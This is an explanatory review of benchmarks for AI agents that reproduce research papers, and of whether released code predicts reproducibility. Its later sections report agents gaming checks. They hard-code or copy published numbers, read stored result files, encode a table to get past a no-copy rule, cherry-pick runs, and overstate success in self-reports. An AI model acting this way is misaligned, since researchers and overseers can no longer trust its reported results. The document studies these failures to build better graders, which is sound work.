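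Running the full benchmark is expensive. A 12-hour attempt with o1 cost about $400 per paper, and grading it cost another $66. Many later systems instead report scores on PaperBench Code-Dev, a cheaper variant that grades only the code development requirements and never runs the code. The highest scores in *ReproAgent* (2026), a paper from August, are for this variant:

| System | Variant | Score |
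|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first scaffold | Full | 21.0% |
| o1, second scaffold | Full | 24.4% |
| o1, second scaffold | Code-Dev | 43.4% |
| DeepCode | Code-Dev | 73.5% |
| ReproAgent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Code-Dev | 73.7% |

LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark scores, also lists 63.5% for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, but doesn't state which variant it used.

The two variants are easy to confuse. *ReproAgent* reports a gain of 53.9 points over the simple agent from 2025, but the older score it uses, 19.8%, is close to what Claude 3.5 Sonnet got on the full benchmark. The gain therefore probably mixes an improvement in agents with a switch to an easier test. For o1, Starace and colleagues fitted a line that relates the two variants:

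full score = 0.45 × Code-Dev score + 0.05

On this line, a Code-Dev score of 73.7% would correspond to about 38% on the full benchmark. This is only a rough illustration, because the relationship was weak even for o1 and could be quite different for a newer agent. But it shows why a Code-Dev score of 73.7% is not evidence that agents have overtaken people, who scored 41.4% on the full benchmark.

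Newer models may also have been trained on the papers' original code. It is online for almost all 20 papers, and Starace and colleagues warned of this risk for future models. Kohler and colleagues looked for this effect in their own test by comparing results on five papers from before their models' training cutoff with results on five from after it. They found no significant difference, but with only ten papers they could have detected only a large one.

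### PaperBenchX and other sciences

For most machine learning papers, the agent can work with a few familiar Python libraries. Other sciences use specialized simulators, where a program can run without errors and produce plausible numbers for the wrong physical system. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in these sciences with 93 tasks built from 93 papers. The papers cover 12 research areas, including antennas, optical devices, chemistry, materials, biology and robotics.

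Each task concerns one claim. The agent receives the paper, the simulator and a specification of what to reproduce and what evidence to submit. As in PaperBench, it doesn't see the rubric, and the evaluators rerun its work from a clean start. They delete all its earlier output and turn off internet access, so only newly generated evidence counts.

The experts who wrote the tasks first had to solve each one themselves in the same software, and two other experts reviewed it. This shows that the tasks can be done with the available tools and time, so an agent's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible. Like PaperBench's addendum, though, the specification gives agents help that an ordinary reader wouldn't have.

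The rubrics contain 3,168 requirements in three stages. Modeling covers the choice of assumptions and settings, execution covers the simulation itself, and validation covers whether the results support the paper's claim. A task counts as fully reproduced if its score is above 90%. Five of the ten configurations scored as follows:

| Model | Average score | Tasks fully reproduced | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
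|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 13 of 93 | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12 of 93 | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7 of 93 | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7 of 93 | 62% | 61% | 42% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2 of 93 | 37% | 41% | 20% |

The difference between the top two is too small to mean much. Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, and Opus 5's attempts on those tasks counted instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the ten models tested, graded every requirement that needed judgment.

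On 71 of the tasks, none of the ten achieved a full reproduction. Average scores varied widely by field, from 34% for radio-frequency filters to 84% for computational materials science.

Attempts that did well in the first two stages, modeling and execution, usually failed to reproduce the task in full. The agent scored at least 80% on both stages in 304 attempts, but only 53 of these (17%) were full reproductions. In one task, on a device that guides light into a chip, GPT-6 Astra got full marks for running the simulation but 42% for validation. Someone who checked only that the agent had built a sensible model and run it to the end would have passed many attempts that didn't support the paper's claim.

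*ReplicationBench* (2025) tests agents on astrophysics papers because most astrophysicists do all their daily work on computers, which means an agent doesn't need a laboratory.

Rebuilding from the text also matters to developers who withhold their code to protect a product or prevent misuse. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether agents could recreate AI tools for biology from limited published information. The agents could match selected functions of some tools, but none clearly reproduced the most complex one. These results suggest that withholding code may not be enough if the paper describes the method in detail.

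### Testing the claim on new data

According to Kohler and colleagues, ReplicatorBench (Nguyen et al., 2026) requires the agent to find new data and use them to test a social science paper's hypothesis, which makes the task a replication rather than a reproduction. In one version, the agent can see the complete paper and its results but not the original analysis code.

Using new data adds another possible reason for a different answer. Suppose a paper finds that a job training program raised wages in one country, and an agent finds no effect in data from another. The agent may have made a mistake, the paper may have left out its definition of wages, or the program may work in one country and not the other. To tell these apart, a checker could first have the agent rebuild the analysis on the original data. If that gives the published result, the agent and the description are probably good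 enough, and the new data are the more likely cause.

### Replica and Faraday

Researchers have also begun to train agents specifically to rebuild results. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a collection of 310 tasks made from 100 papers. The paper uses "replicate" to mean rebuilding a paper's experiments. In each task, a program removes one figure from a paper, and the agent has an hour and one-seventh of a graphics processor to recreate it. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent often has to design a smaller version that still tests the same claim.

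Since a small experiment may not give the published numbers, Falck and colleagues had an LLM judge grade each attempt on five things:

- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well the results support the paper's claim
- whether the agent really carried out the experiment that the paper describes
- whether it made good use of the computing time
- whether it followed its instructions and didn't cheat

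Falck and colleagues then used the judge's scores to train Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter agent that directs a much larger coding agent based on GPT-5.5. They tested it on 68 tasks it hadn't trained on, all from papers that apply AI to science. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of these tasks, and its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. They also report that it won on 73% of the machine learning tasks, but it had trained on those.

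In one 2002 paper, a neural network learns to produce a regular on-off signal. At first, the training failed for both Faraday and GPT-5.5. Faraday's coding agent tried to set the network's weights by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5, working alone, steered the network towards the right behavior through its starting weights and extra training objectives, then picked a version that showed the desired result. Its figure could look right even though the network hadn't learned the signal in the way the paper claims is possible.

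How much better Faraday really is depends on the judge. Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank some of the same attempts and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. If there are no ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2:

| Comparison | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert | 0.19 | About 60% |
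| Two experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Judge and the same judge again | 0.66 | 83% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The comparison may make the judge look worse than it is, because Falck and colleagues chose attempts on which their judge and a simpler one disagreed. Still, the judge is much more consistent with itself than with experts. Since Faraday trained on the judge's scores and the other agents didn't, some of Faraday's lead may come from learning what this judge scores highly.

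A second human study addressed the question more directly, but only for cases where the judge rated Faraday as much better. Experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 such cases. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday on average.

Newer papers were harder for every agent in the study. Falck and colleagues suggest that this is because newer experiments use more computing and are harder to scale down, and because the models' training data contains less about them. If the second reason is right, agents rebuild famous old papers partly from memory, and their scores overstate how well they would do with a new paper.

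### What a high score says about AI research

Starace and colleagues proposed PaperBench as a way for AI companies to measure whether their models could do AI research on their own. A high score on the full benchmark would be good evidence that a model can do part of this work, because the agent must understand an unfamiliar method, write a large program without an example to copy, and run and debug experiments for hours. Researchers need all of these skills to test their own ideas.

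Some of the hardest work is already done when a paper is published, because the researchers have chosen a question, had an idea, and thrown out the versions that didn't work. The paper gives an agent a method that is supposed to succeed and a rough description of what success looks like. If the agent's first attempt fails, it has good reason to keep looking for a bug, whereas a researcher testing a new idea has to decide whether there is a bug or the idea is bad.

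Falck and colleagues argue that the gap is smaller than it seems, because papers omit so much that an agent has to form and test hypotheses to fill in the details. They had Claude invent 20 variations on real papers, each with a different dataset or claim, and their judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19. However, nobody had checked the judge against experts on such tasks, and the agent still received the question and most of the method.

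*FrontierCS 2* (2026) tests something closer to original research. It takes the code released with a computer science paper, deletes the paper's contribution and requires the agent to write a replacement that performs better than the original. The agent can't succeed just by following the paper's description, although the problem and the measure of success are still chosen for it.

Another limitation is the small scale of the experiments. The scripts that agents wrote for PaperBench in 2025 ran for an average of five and a half minutes, and Replica allows an hour. Falck and colleagues tried eight larger tasks, each with up to eight powerful graphics processors, and Faraday beat Claude on five of them. Eight tasks are too few to show whether skill on small experiments carries over to large ones.

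OpenAI now uses tasks closer to its researchers' daily work to assess whether its models could help improve AI. In one test described in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model must fix real bugs in the company's research experiments that had taken its staff hours or days. In another, it must improve the training of a small language model within a fixed computing budget.

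## How well released code predicts reproduction

An agent that rebuilds a result from a paper's text has to guess any details the text leaves out. Released code removes much of the guessing, so papers with code should be easier to reproduce. The size of this effect matters for automated checking because a program can detect a link to code in seconds, and the most ambitious estimate of how much AI research is reproducible depends on such links.

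### Twenty-two highly cited papers

The most widely used figures come from Gundersen and colleagues, who chose the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016. They dropped eight of the 30 because they could not realistically get the data or hardware, and spent up to 40 hours on each of the other 22. They used the original code if they could find it, and otherwise wrote their own and ran it on the public data.

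| What the authors shared | Papers | Reproduced | Partly reproduced | Failed | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Data only | 15 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

They reproduced, at least in part, 6 of the 7 papers with code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 with data alone (33%). The paper-by-paper results in the published article add up to these totals and agree with its abstract. The preprint's table labels several of the same papers differently, which would give 5 of 7, although the preprint's abstract reports 86%.

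A paper counts as "reproduced" if every experiment the team completed agreed with the paper, even if the team did not complete them all. The five fully reproduced papers with code contained 55 experiments, and the team completed 19. For one paper, it completed one experiment out of ten. When code was available, the team attempted only the experiments that the code covered.

Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the result. Going by the percentages in the table, 20 of 45 completed experiments succeeded for papers with code (44%), against 41 of 74 for papers without (55%). The reversal comes from two papers. All 24 completed experiments failed for one paper with code, while 34 of 46 succeeded for one without. Excluding these two, the counts are 20 of 21 with code and 7 of 28 without. Counting papers is fairer here because experiments from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together,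 but the reversal shows how much depends on a few papers.

The reproduction rates also depend on what counts as code. Two papers came with compiled programs rather than readable source code. The team grouped them with the papers that shared only data, and reproduced neither. An automated checker that looks for links would probably count both as having code, which would make the rates 6 of 9 (67%) for papers with code and 5 of 13 (38%) for papers with only data.

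### How uncertain the two rates are

The Wilson interval is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a percentage from a small sample. If a share p of n papers succeeded, the 95% interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 6 of 7 papers, this gives 0.73 ± 0.24, or about 49% to 97%. For 5 of 15, it gives about 15% to 58%. The intervals overlap, so the true rates could be much closer together than 86% and 33%.

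Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The data therefore favor code only weakly and leave the size of the advantage very uncertain.

The sample is also unusual because its papers are highly cited and all appeared before the main conferences had reproducibility checklists. Highly cited papers may be easier to reproduce, since many people have managed to use them.

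### Documentation of data and of code

Gundersen and colleagues also recorded 20 kinds of problem and compared them with the outcomes. Problems with data went with failure:

| Problem | Papers affected | Papers not reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset online differs from the one in the paper | 5 | 5 |
| The paper doesn't describe how the authors split the data | 4 | 4 |
| The authors didn't share the processed version of the data | 4 | 3 |
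| The authors shared the method's code but not the experiment's | 5 | 1 |
| It is unclear which version of the code the authors used | 3 | 0 |
| The code has poor documentation | 1 | 0 |

They conclude that authors need to document their data well, but that the quality of the code's documentation hardly matters as long as the code is available.

The finding about data makes sense, because nobody can get the same accuracy from different test images except by luck, but the evidence for it is weak. If the mismatched datasets were unrelated to the outcome, all five papers would still be among the 11 failures about 2% of the time, and anyone who checks 20 kinds of problem will often find a coincidence that unlikely.

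The finding about code is weaker still. Only papers with code can have badly documented code, and the team failed to reproduce just one of the seven papers that had readable code. One failure is too few to show a clear link between any flaw in the code and failure to reproduce the paper.

Larger studies from computer security suggest that documentation does matter, at least when time is short. *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,009 papers, 579 of which had code or other artifacts. The team allowed about an hour of setup and debugging for each artifact and got 35% to run. They succeeded with 78 of the 167 repositories that had complete instructions (47%), but with only 20% of those that had an empty README. An hour is often too short to work out what undocumented code does, though someone with 40 hours can do it.

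### Results from 298 repositories

An earlier study by the same group found a much lower success rate for papers with code. In *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues examined 744 security papers that use machine learning and tried to run the code of the 298 that had released it. They spent at most an hour on setup and debugging and up to ten hours on training, and accepted results within 5% of the published ones. They could not get 56% of the repositories to run, and only 20% ran and gave the claimed results.

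Much of the difference between 20% and 86% probably comes from effort. The quickest of Gundersen's seven papers with code took eight hours, and the average was 25. The criteria also differ, since Gundersen's team called a paper partly reproduced if at least one experiment matched. A success rate for papers with code therefore means little without the time limit and the rule for success. The security study has no comparison group, because the team didn't try to rebuild the papers without code.

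*A MCDM-Based Framework for Quantifying Reproducibility Readiness in Machine Learning Research* (Leščinskaitė, Paulavičius and Filatovas, 2026) used 139 of these papers to test whether simple criteria predict reproduction. The sample seems to contain only papers that had released some code, so it can show whether the completeness of the code predicts reproduction, but not whether releasing code does. Reproduction succeeded for 27% of the papers whose code scored well, the same share as in the full sample, so the code score did not help predict reproduction.

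A combined score that gave equal weight to data, code, README, trained weights, hyperparameters, training description and readability did better. Of the 65 papers with high scores, 40% had been reproduced, compared with 15% of the 74 with low scores. This difference is probably somewhat optimistic, because Leščinskaitė and colleagues chose the criteria and the cut-off partly using the same data. The score also predicted results for individual papers poorly. It was right for 64% of them, while predicting failure every time would have been right for 73%.

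### The estimate that 64% of papers are reproducible

Coakley and colleagues used the 86% and 33% to estimate how much of the research at five leading AI conferences is reproducible. Their language model found that 64% of empirical papers in 2024 had both open code and open data, 27% had only open data, and 9% relied on private data. The estimate multiplies the first two shares by the corresponding rates:

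0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33 = 0.55 + 0.09 = 0.64

The result happens to equal the share of papers with code and data. For 2014, when 11% of papers had both, the same calculation gives 28%.

Nobody reproduced any of these papers for the estimate, and Coakley and colleagues call it highly uncertain. It depends on several assumptions:

- The two rates apply to every conference and every year, although they come from 22 famous papers published between 2012 and 2016.
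- A paper that mentions a link has code as useful as the code Gundersen's team found.
- A partial reproduction counts as a reproduction.
- Papers with private data add nothing. This could make the estimate too low, but by no more than nine points.

Changing the assumptions one at a time shows how much they matter:

| Calculation for 2024 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| As published | 64% |
| Both rates at the bottom of their Wilson intervals | 35% |
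| Both rates at the top | 78% |
| 35% of code links lead to no usable code, as Hicsonmez and colleagues found at CVPR 2025 | 52% |
| Only full reproductions count (5 of 7 and 1 of 15) | 48% |

The range from 35% to 78% is slightly too wide for a 95% interval, because both rates are unlikely to be at their extremes at the same time. But it accounts only for the uncertainty from small samples, not the possibility that the old rates no longer apply.

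The rise since 2014 is more certain than the level only if the two rates have stayed the same. The calculation holds them fixed, so all of the growth from 28% to 64% comes from papers mentioning more code and data. But the rates may well have changed. The few authors who released code at first may have been unusually careful. Now that most release it, many may upload whatever they have, so the success rate for papers with code could have fallen.

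### RECLAIM's three tiers

RECLAIM provides newer evidence and includes papers without code. Salunkhe and colleagues divided its 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers into three tiers by what their authors had released, then had four agents try to reproduce one preselected result from each paper. A language model graded the runs from their logs and outputs.

| Tier | What the authors released | Papers | Best agent | Reproduced |
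|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Code, data and weights | 34 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% |
| Retrain | Code and data | 33 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27% |
| Reimplement | No code, but the data are public | 33 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 15% |

All four agents did worst on the papers without code. Together they succeeded in 60 of 268 attempts on papers with code (22%) and 13 of 132 on papers without it (10%).

For individual agents, the differences are less certain. DeepSeek reproduced 14 papers in the Run tier, 9 in Retrain and 4 in Reimplement. Only the gap between Run and Reimplement is statistically significant (z = 2.7; the 5% threshold is 1.96). The gap between Run and Retrain is not significant (z = 1.2), and neither is the gap between Retrain and Reimplement (z ≈ 1.5), which is the closest to a test of code alone. Among the other three agents, success in Run and Retrain differed by less than nine points,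 so trained weights helped much less consistently than code.

Of the 73 successful runs, 58 used the authors' main script. Papers in the Reimplement tier had no such script, so nearly all of the 60 successes with released code came from running that script. This fits the explanation that code helps because the agent can execute it, and not only because it clarifies the text.

### Failing with everything available

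Even in the Run tier, where Salunkhe and colleagues had confirmed that the artifacts were accessible, the best agent failed on 20 of 34 papers. Across all four agents, 24 of the 136 attempts in this tier ran the right experiment but got a result outside the tolerance, and 18 measured the wrong released artifact, such as weights other than those used for the published number. Authors were partly responsible for such mix-ups, since for seven papers the released configuration or model description gave a setting that differed from the one in the paper.

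Other failures came from the checker's machine. The processors in the researchers' computing cluster could not run prebuilt versions of some libraries, which caused five of the eight installation failures the agent MiniMax-M2.7 had in this tier. DeepSeek solved the same problem on one paper by building the library from source.

Lack of computing time explains few of the failures. Unsuccessful attempts used 29% of their budget on average. On the 12 papers with the largest budgets, the agents used about 6% of the available time and succeeded once in 48 attempts. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent rebuilt the method but stopped without comparing any part of it with the paper's numbers, and 38 of those runs were in the Reimplement tier. A scaffold that required this comparison before the agent could finish might prevent some of these failures.

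The rates also depend on which agents were tested. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost, and tested three models with downloadable weights and one from Meta. Stronger models would probably succeed more often, especially in the Run tier, since they have solved nearly all of CORE-Bench. They might also be better at rebuilding methods from the text, so the gap between the tiers could grow or shrink. Each agent tried each paper only once, which adds uncertainty.

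### Why the tiers are not a fair comparison

Neither study was randomized. Each paper's authors decided whether to release code, and whatever influenced that decision may also have made the paper easier or harder to reproduce, a problem called confounding. For example, careful researchers may both share their code and describe their experiments better, and companies may withhold code for their most complex systems.

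A made-up example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 100 papers come from careful teams and 100 from careless ones. Careful teams release code for 80% of their papers, and careless teams for 20%. A checker who never opens the code reproduces 60% of the careful teams' papers and 20% of the careless teams' papers.

| | From careful teams | From careless teams | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
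| 100 papers with code | 80 | 20 | 48 + 4 = 52% |
| 100 papers without code | 20 | 80 | 12 + 16 = 28% |

Papers with code reproduced 24 points more often, although the code had no effect on whether they reproduced. A conference can still use this difference to predict which papers will reproduce. Forcing careless teams to release their code would not make more papers reproduce, and a code link would stop being a useful predictor because every paper would have one.

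Salunkhe and colleagues reduced one source of confounding by choosing papers from each tier across similar ranges of computing requirements. They note that they could not remove another, which is that the agents' models may have seen the released code during training. This would raise success in the Run and Retrain tiers.

### Removing code from the same papers

Varying the amount of code while keeping the papers the same removes confounding between papers. Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Reproduction to Replication* with AutoExperiment, a benchmark built from the working code of four machine learning papers. They chose 85 important functions, averaging 26 lines each, and deleted between one and five at a time. The agent received the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed. It had to write the missing functions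 and reproduce every result to within 5% of the original code's output.

| Model | One function missing | Two functions missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 2.1% |

Most models hardly ever succeeded when five functions were missing. The tasks at every level came from the same four papers, so the authors' care, the topic and the quality of the text can't explain the decline.

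Multiplying the success rates for individual functions predicts much of the decline. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets one function right 36.5% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it should get two right 0.365² = 13% of the time and five right 0.6% of the time. Rebuilding a whole paper takes many such steps, so even a model that rarely makes a mistake on each step can often fail at the whole task. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would score much higher, but their success rates multiply in the same way.

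The agents could also infer a lot about the missing code from the code that remained. With one function missing, GPT-4o succeeded 34.1% of the time without the paper, almost as often as with it. With four missing, it never succeeded without the paper. Working code can therefore make up for gaps in the text, but less well when more of the code is missing.

AutoExperiment shows that having the code makes a result easier to obtain, but not how much an ordinary code release helps. Kim and colleagues chose well-documented repositories, installed the software in advance and confirmed that the code gave the published results. Code linked from a typical paper comes with none of these guarantees.

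### What a code link adds to a prediction

A link is worth less than code, because some links lead nowhere. Suppose 65% of links lead to usable code, as at CVPR 2025, and papers with dead links do as well as papers without code. The two studies that include papers without code then give these predictions:

| Who attempts the reproduction | No link | Link | Usable code confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
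| Gundersen's team, up to 40 hours | 33% | 67% | 86% |
| RECLAIM's four agents, averaged | 10% | 18% | 22% |

In both rows, a code link roughly doubles the chance of success, but that chance depends far more on who attempts the reproduction and what counts as success. Opening the link takes little effort and improves the prediction further. RECLAIM's agents are still more likely to fail than succeed, even when the code is confirmed.

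Raff's finding that released code made no significant difference doesn't contradict this, because he never used the code. He reproduced 68% of the papers with released code and 59% of the others, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +21 percentage points.

Raff's result is some evidence against confounding. If papers with code did better mainly because their authors were more careful, they should have done clearly better for Raff too. They did not, which suggests that most of the advantage in the other studies comes from using the code. However, the papers he tried to reproduce date from 2017 or earlier, and a difference of 21 points would still allow for a good deal of confounding.

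## Grading a reproduction and catching false success

The agents in RECLAIM claimed to have reproduced 128 results, but the auditor, the LLM judge that graded the runs, credited them with only 73. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents both overstated and understated their success. MiniMax-M2.7, the weakest of the four agents, claimed 43 successes and the auditor credited it with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest, claimed 19 and the auditor credited it with 27. Self-grading would therefore have ranked MiniMax-M2.7 far above DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

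Comparing the agent's number with the paper's is not enough either, because an agent can get the right number without doing the experiment. This is false success, and it takes four main forms:

| Form | In the tomato paper | What gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Number repeated from the paper | The agent reads 91.2% in the abstract and enters it in its report | No run printed the number |
| Stored value read from the repository | The agent's script opens the authors' `results.csv` and prints the accuracy saved there | The script fails if the checker deletes the file |
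| Constant written into the code | The script trains a network, then prints 91.2% whatever happens | The number stays the same when the data change |
| Smaller experiment in place of the real one | The script tests 100 easy photographs instead of all 1,000 | The log shows too few photographs |

The first three forms give a perfect match, which can be suspicious because a neural network retrained from scratch rarely reaches exactly the published accuracy.

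Using stored files is sometimes legitimate. If an experiment takes hundreds of hours, a checker can start from the paper's raw measurements and recompute only the final table. This tests the analysis but not the experiment, so the grade should include the run's starting point.

### How often agents copy the answer

Baek and Pradel (2026), in *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation*, measured copying with Artisan, an agent that writes a script to regenerate a table from a paper's artifacts. They tested it on 60 tables from 23 software engineering papers. They had already reproduced each table by hand, so an agent could succeed without copying.

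Artisan shows the agent the table with question marks in place of the digits. In an early version, the agent could see the numbers but was instructed not to put the table's text in the script. The agent got around this by converting the table into an encoded string and having the script decode it.

Two judges check each script. The first runs it in a fresh container and compares the output with the paper. The second, a language model, reads the script and rejects it if it only copies results. A rejected agent can try again. With GPT-5.1, the results were:

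| System | Genuine reproductions | Copied results | All matching tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artisan | 44 | 2 | 46 |
| Artisan without the second judge | 27 | 21 | 48 |
| mini-swe-agent, a general coding agent | 14 | 12 | 26 |

A grader that only compared numbers would have scored Artisan higher without the second judge, although nearly half of the matches in that version were copies. The second judge also seems to have made Artisan better at reproducing results, since genuine reproductions rose from 27 to 44.

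Baek and Pradel examined 30 scripts with copied results to see where the numbers came from. Twelve took them from results saved among the artifacts, seven from the table in the paper's PDF, and seven from output stored in a notebook. In three cases the agent inferred the numbers from the surrounding text, and in one it downloaded a preprint of the paper. Hiding the target table therefore removes only one of several sources.

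The second judge accepted 3 of the 30 copied scripts and wrongly rejected 2 of 60 genuine ones. In one wrong rejection, the script ran the authors' analysis, which wrote its results to a file, and then printed that file. The judge can't run anything, so it mistook the new file for an old one. It was less reliable at identifying how much of the work a script repeated, and wrongly classified 11 of 30 scripts that started from stored raw data as full reproductions.

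A strict grader can also expose authors' mistakes. Baek and Pradel compared a paper with its artifacts whenever a sound script kept producing numbers that differed from the paper's. They found 20 inconsistencies in 13 of the 23 papers, and all 13 had a badge for reusable artifacts. Nine arose because the public artifacts differed from those the authors had used, and most of the others were copying or rounding errors. The authors confirmed 14 of the 16 cases reported to them.

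### When reproduction is impossible

An honest agent must sometimes report that it cannot reproduce a result. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, tested this with SocSci-Repro-Bench, a set of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In ten of the tasks, the necessary data or code are missing, and the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced. Two agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, attempted every task three times:

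| What the agent received | Impossible tasks: Claude Code | Impossible tasks: Codex | All tasks: Claude Code | All tasks: Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 100% | 100% | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| The same, plus the paper | 63.3% | 90.0% | 94.5% | 65.4% |
| The same, plus an instruction to favor results close to the paper's | 70.0% | 60.0% | 94.1% | 74.1% |

With the paper available, Claude Code gave a wrong answer in 11 of its 30 attempts at impossible tasks, often by copying the number from the text. Its overall accuracy still rose slightly, because the paper helped with some of the possible tasks. Judging by overall accuracy alone would therefore favor making the paper available, even though this produces more false successes.

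Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the low scores in the last row to the extra instruction. That explanation fits Codex, whose score fell from 90% to 60% when they added the instruction. Claude Code did no worse with the instruction than with the paper alone, so the paper itself seems to be the problem for that agent. Ten tasks are too few to measure either effect precisely.

They also suspected that agents could look up or recall a result if they knew which paper it came from. On the social science tasks in CORE-Bench, both agents scored 100% with the papers' titles and authors visible. Without them, Claude Code scored 88.9% and Codex 76.5%. Recall can't explain the whole decline, because Codex also failed to produce any answer on 16.7% of the anonymized tasks, up from none. Removing the names may have made some of the code harder to run.

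### Tracing each number to a run

A provenance audit asks where a number came from. RECLAIM's auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, can read the files that the agent left behind and run short commands on them. It works through five steps:

1. It looks for the run that produced each number in the agent's report.
2. It compares the data, settings and scale of that run with the match target.
3. If the records don't settle a claim, it writes its own script and recomputes the metric from the saved outputs.
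4. It records each violation with a low, medium or high severity.
5. It gives the run a score from 0 to 10.

If an agent reported 91.2% accuracy for the tomato paper, the auditor would find the line in the log where the program printed that figure. The auditor would check that the test covered all 1,000 photographs, then count the correct answers in the saved predictions.

Ordinary code then turns the score into a verdict. A run with at least 8 points counts as reproduced, and one with 6 or 7 counts as a partial result. A high-severity violation, such as a number copied from the paper or hard-coded, sets the score to zero regardless of what the auditor gave. If the auditor found no evidence that the code ran, any score of 6 or above drops to 1. These rules limit the effect of overly high scores from the language model.

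The auditor gave 55 runs, about one in seven, a score of zero for breaking the integrity rules. Not all of these runs were attempts to deceive. In one, DeepSeek couldn't install a library on the cluster's processors, so it wrote a replacement and never checked that the two gave the same output. The auditor disqualified the run because nobody could know whether the resulting number measured the right thing.

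The auditor never reruns the experiment, so a convincing file of invented predictions could pass. The agents could also edit their own command logs without RECLAIM detecting it. Rerunning every attempt on a clean machine, as PaperBench does, would remove much of this risk, but it could have added up to about $3,800 in computing costs to a study that cost $4,835. ReAgent, Shen and colleagues' system for auditing papers written by AI agents, is a compromise between the two approaches. It first inspects the code, then runs the experiments relevant to the paper's claims.

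### How far to trust the judge

To test the auditor, three people split up the 396 runs that had started and graded them without seeing its verdicts. Against their grades, the auditor had an F1 of 0.82 on whether a run had reproduced its result. Only one person graded each run, so the test couldn't measure how often two people would agree. The graders also worked from the same saved files as the auditor, so an edited log could have misled both.

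The judge in PaperBench has almost the same F1, 0.83. Starace and colleagues measured it on JudgeEval, a test set of attempts that people had graded against the papers' rubrics. The two figures measure different things because RECLAIM's auditor makes one decision about a whole run, while PaperBench's judge decides on hundreds of small requirements per paper. A single mistake by the auditor mislabels a failed run as a success or the reverse, but many of the judge's mistakes can cancel out in the final score.

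For RECLAIM, the F1 allows a rough estimate of how far the published success rate could be off. F1 can also be written as:

F1 = 2 × successes both found / (successes the auditor found + successes people found)

The auditor found 73 successes. If it missed none, an F1 of 0.82 means that human graders would find about 51 successes and that the auditor wrongly passed the other 22 runs. If all 73 are right, human graders would find about 105 and the auditor missed 32. The published rate of 18% could therefore correspond to anything from 13% to 26% by human grading, so a difference of a few points between two agents means little.

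For PaperBench, the effect depends on whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Suppose a rubric has 400 equally weighted requirements and an attempt really meets 100 of them, for a true score of 25%. Three judges with the same F1 would give it different scores:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Requirements passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 100 | 25% |
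| Lenient | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 124 | 31% |
| Strict | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 81 | 20% |

A benchmark should therefore publish precision and recall as well as F1. A judge that is equally lenient with every agent may still rank them correctly, but their scores will be too high.

It also helps to test how well a judge catches invalid results. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports such a test on 409 tasks from eight papers, which agents attempted once with the original code and once with a version prepared for reproduction. Human reviewers found 33 invalid outcomes with the original code but only 6 with the prepared version. Codex, acting as auditor, caught 5 of those 6 and raised one false alarm, so its precision and recall were both 83%. Missing one more would have lowered its recall to 67%, so when false successes are this rare, even a large sample can provide little evidence of how well a judge detects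 them.

Graders can also wrongly conclude that a paper's result is false. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* mentions that the organizers of the ICML 2026 Open Reproductions project withdrew one such claim because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

### Testing checkers on planted errors

To measure how many errors a checker misses, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. They usually plant mistakes in a paper and count how many the checker finds.

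*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measures how well models find errors in studies that evaluate economic policies. Its benchmark, CRED, is based on a classification of the errors such studies can contain. In early 2025, the first reasoning models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July a configuration called Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The cheapest way to find half of the errors also cost about 90 times less than a year earlier.

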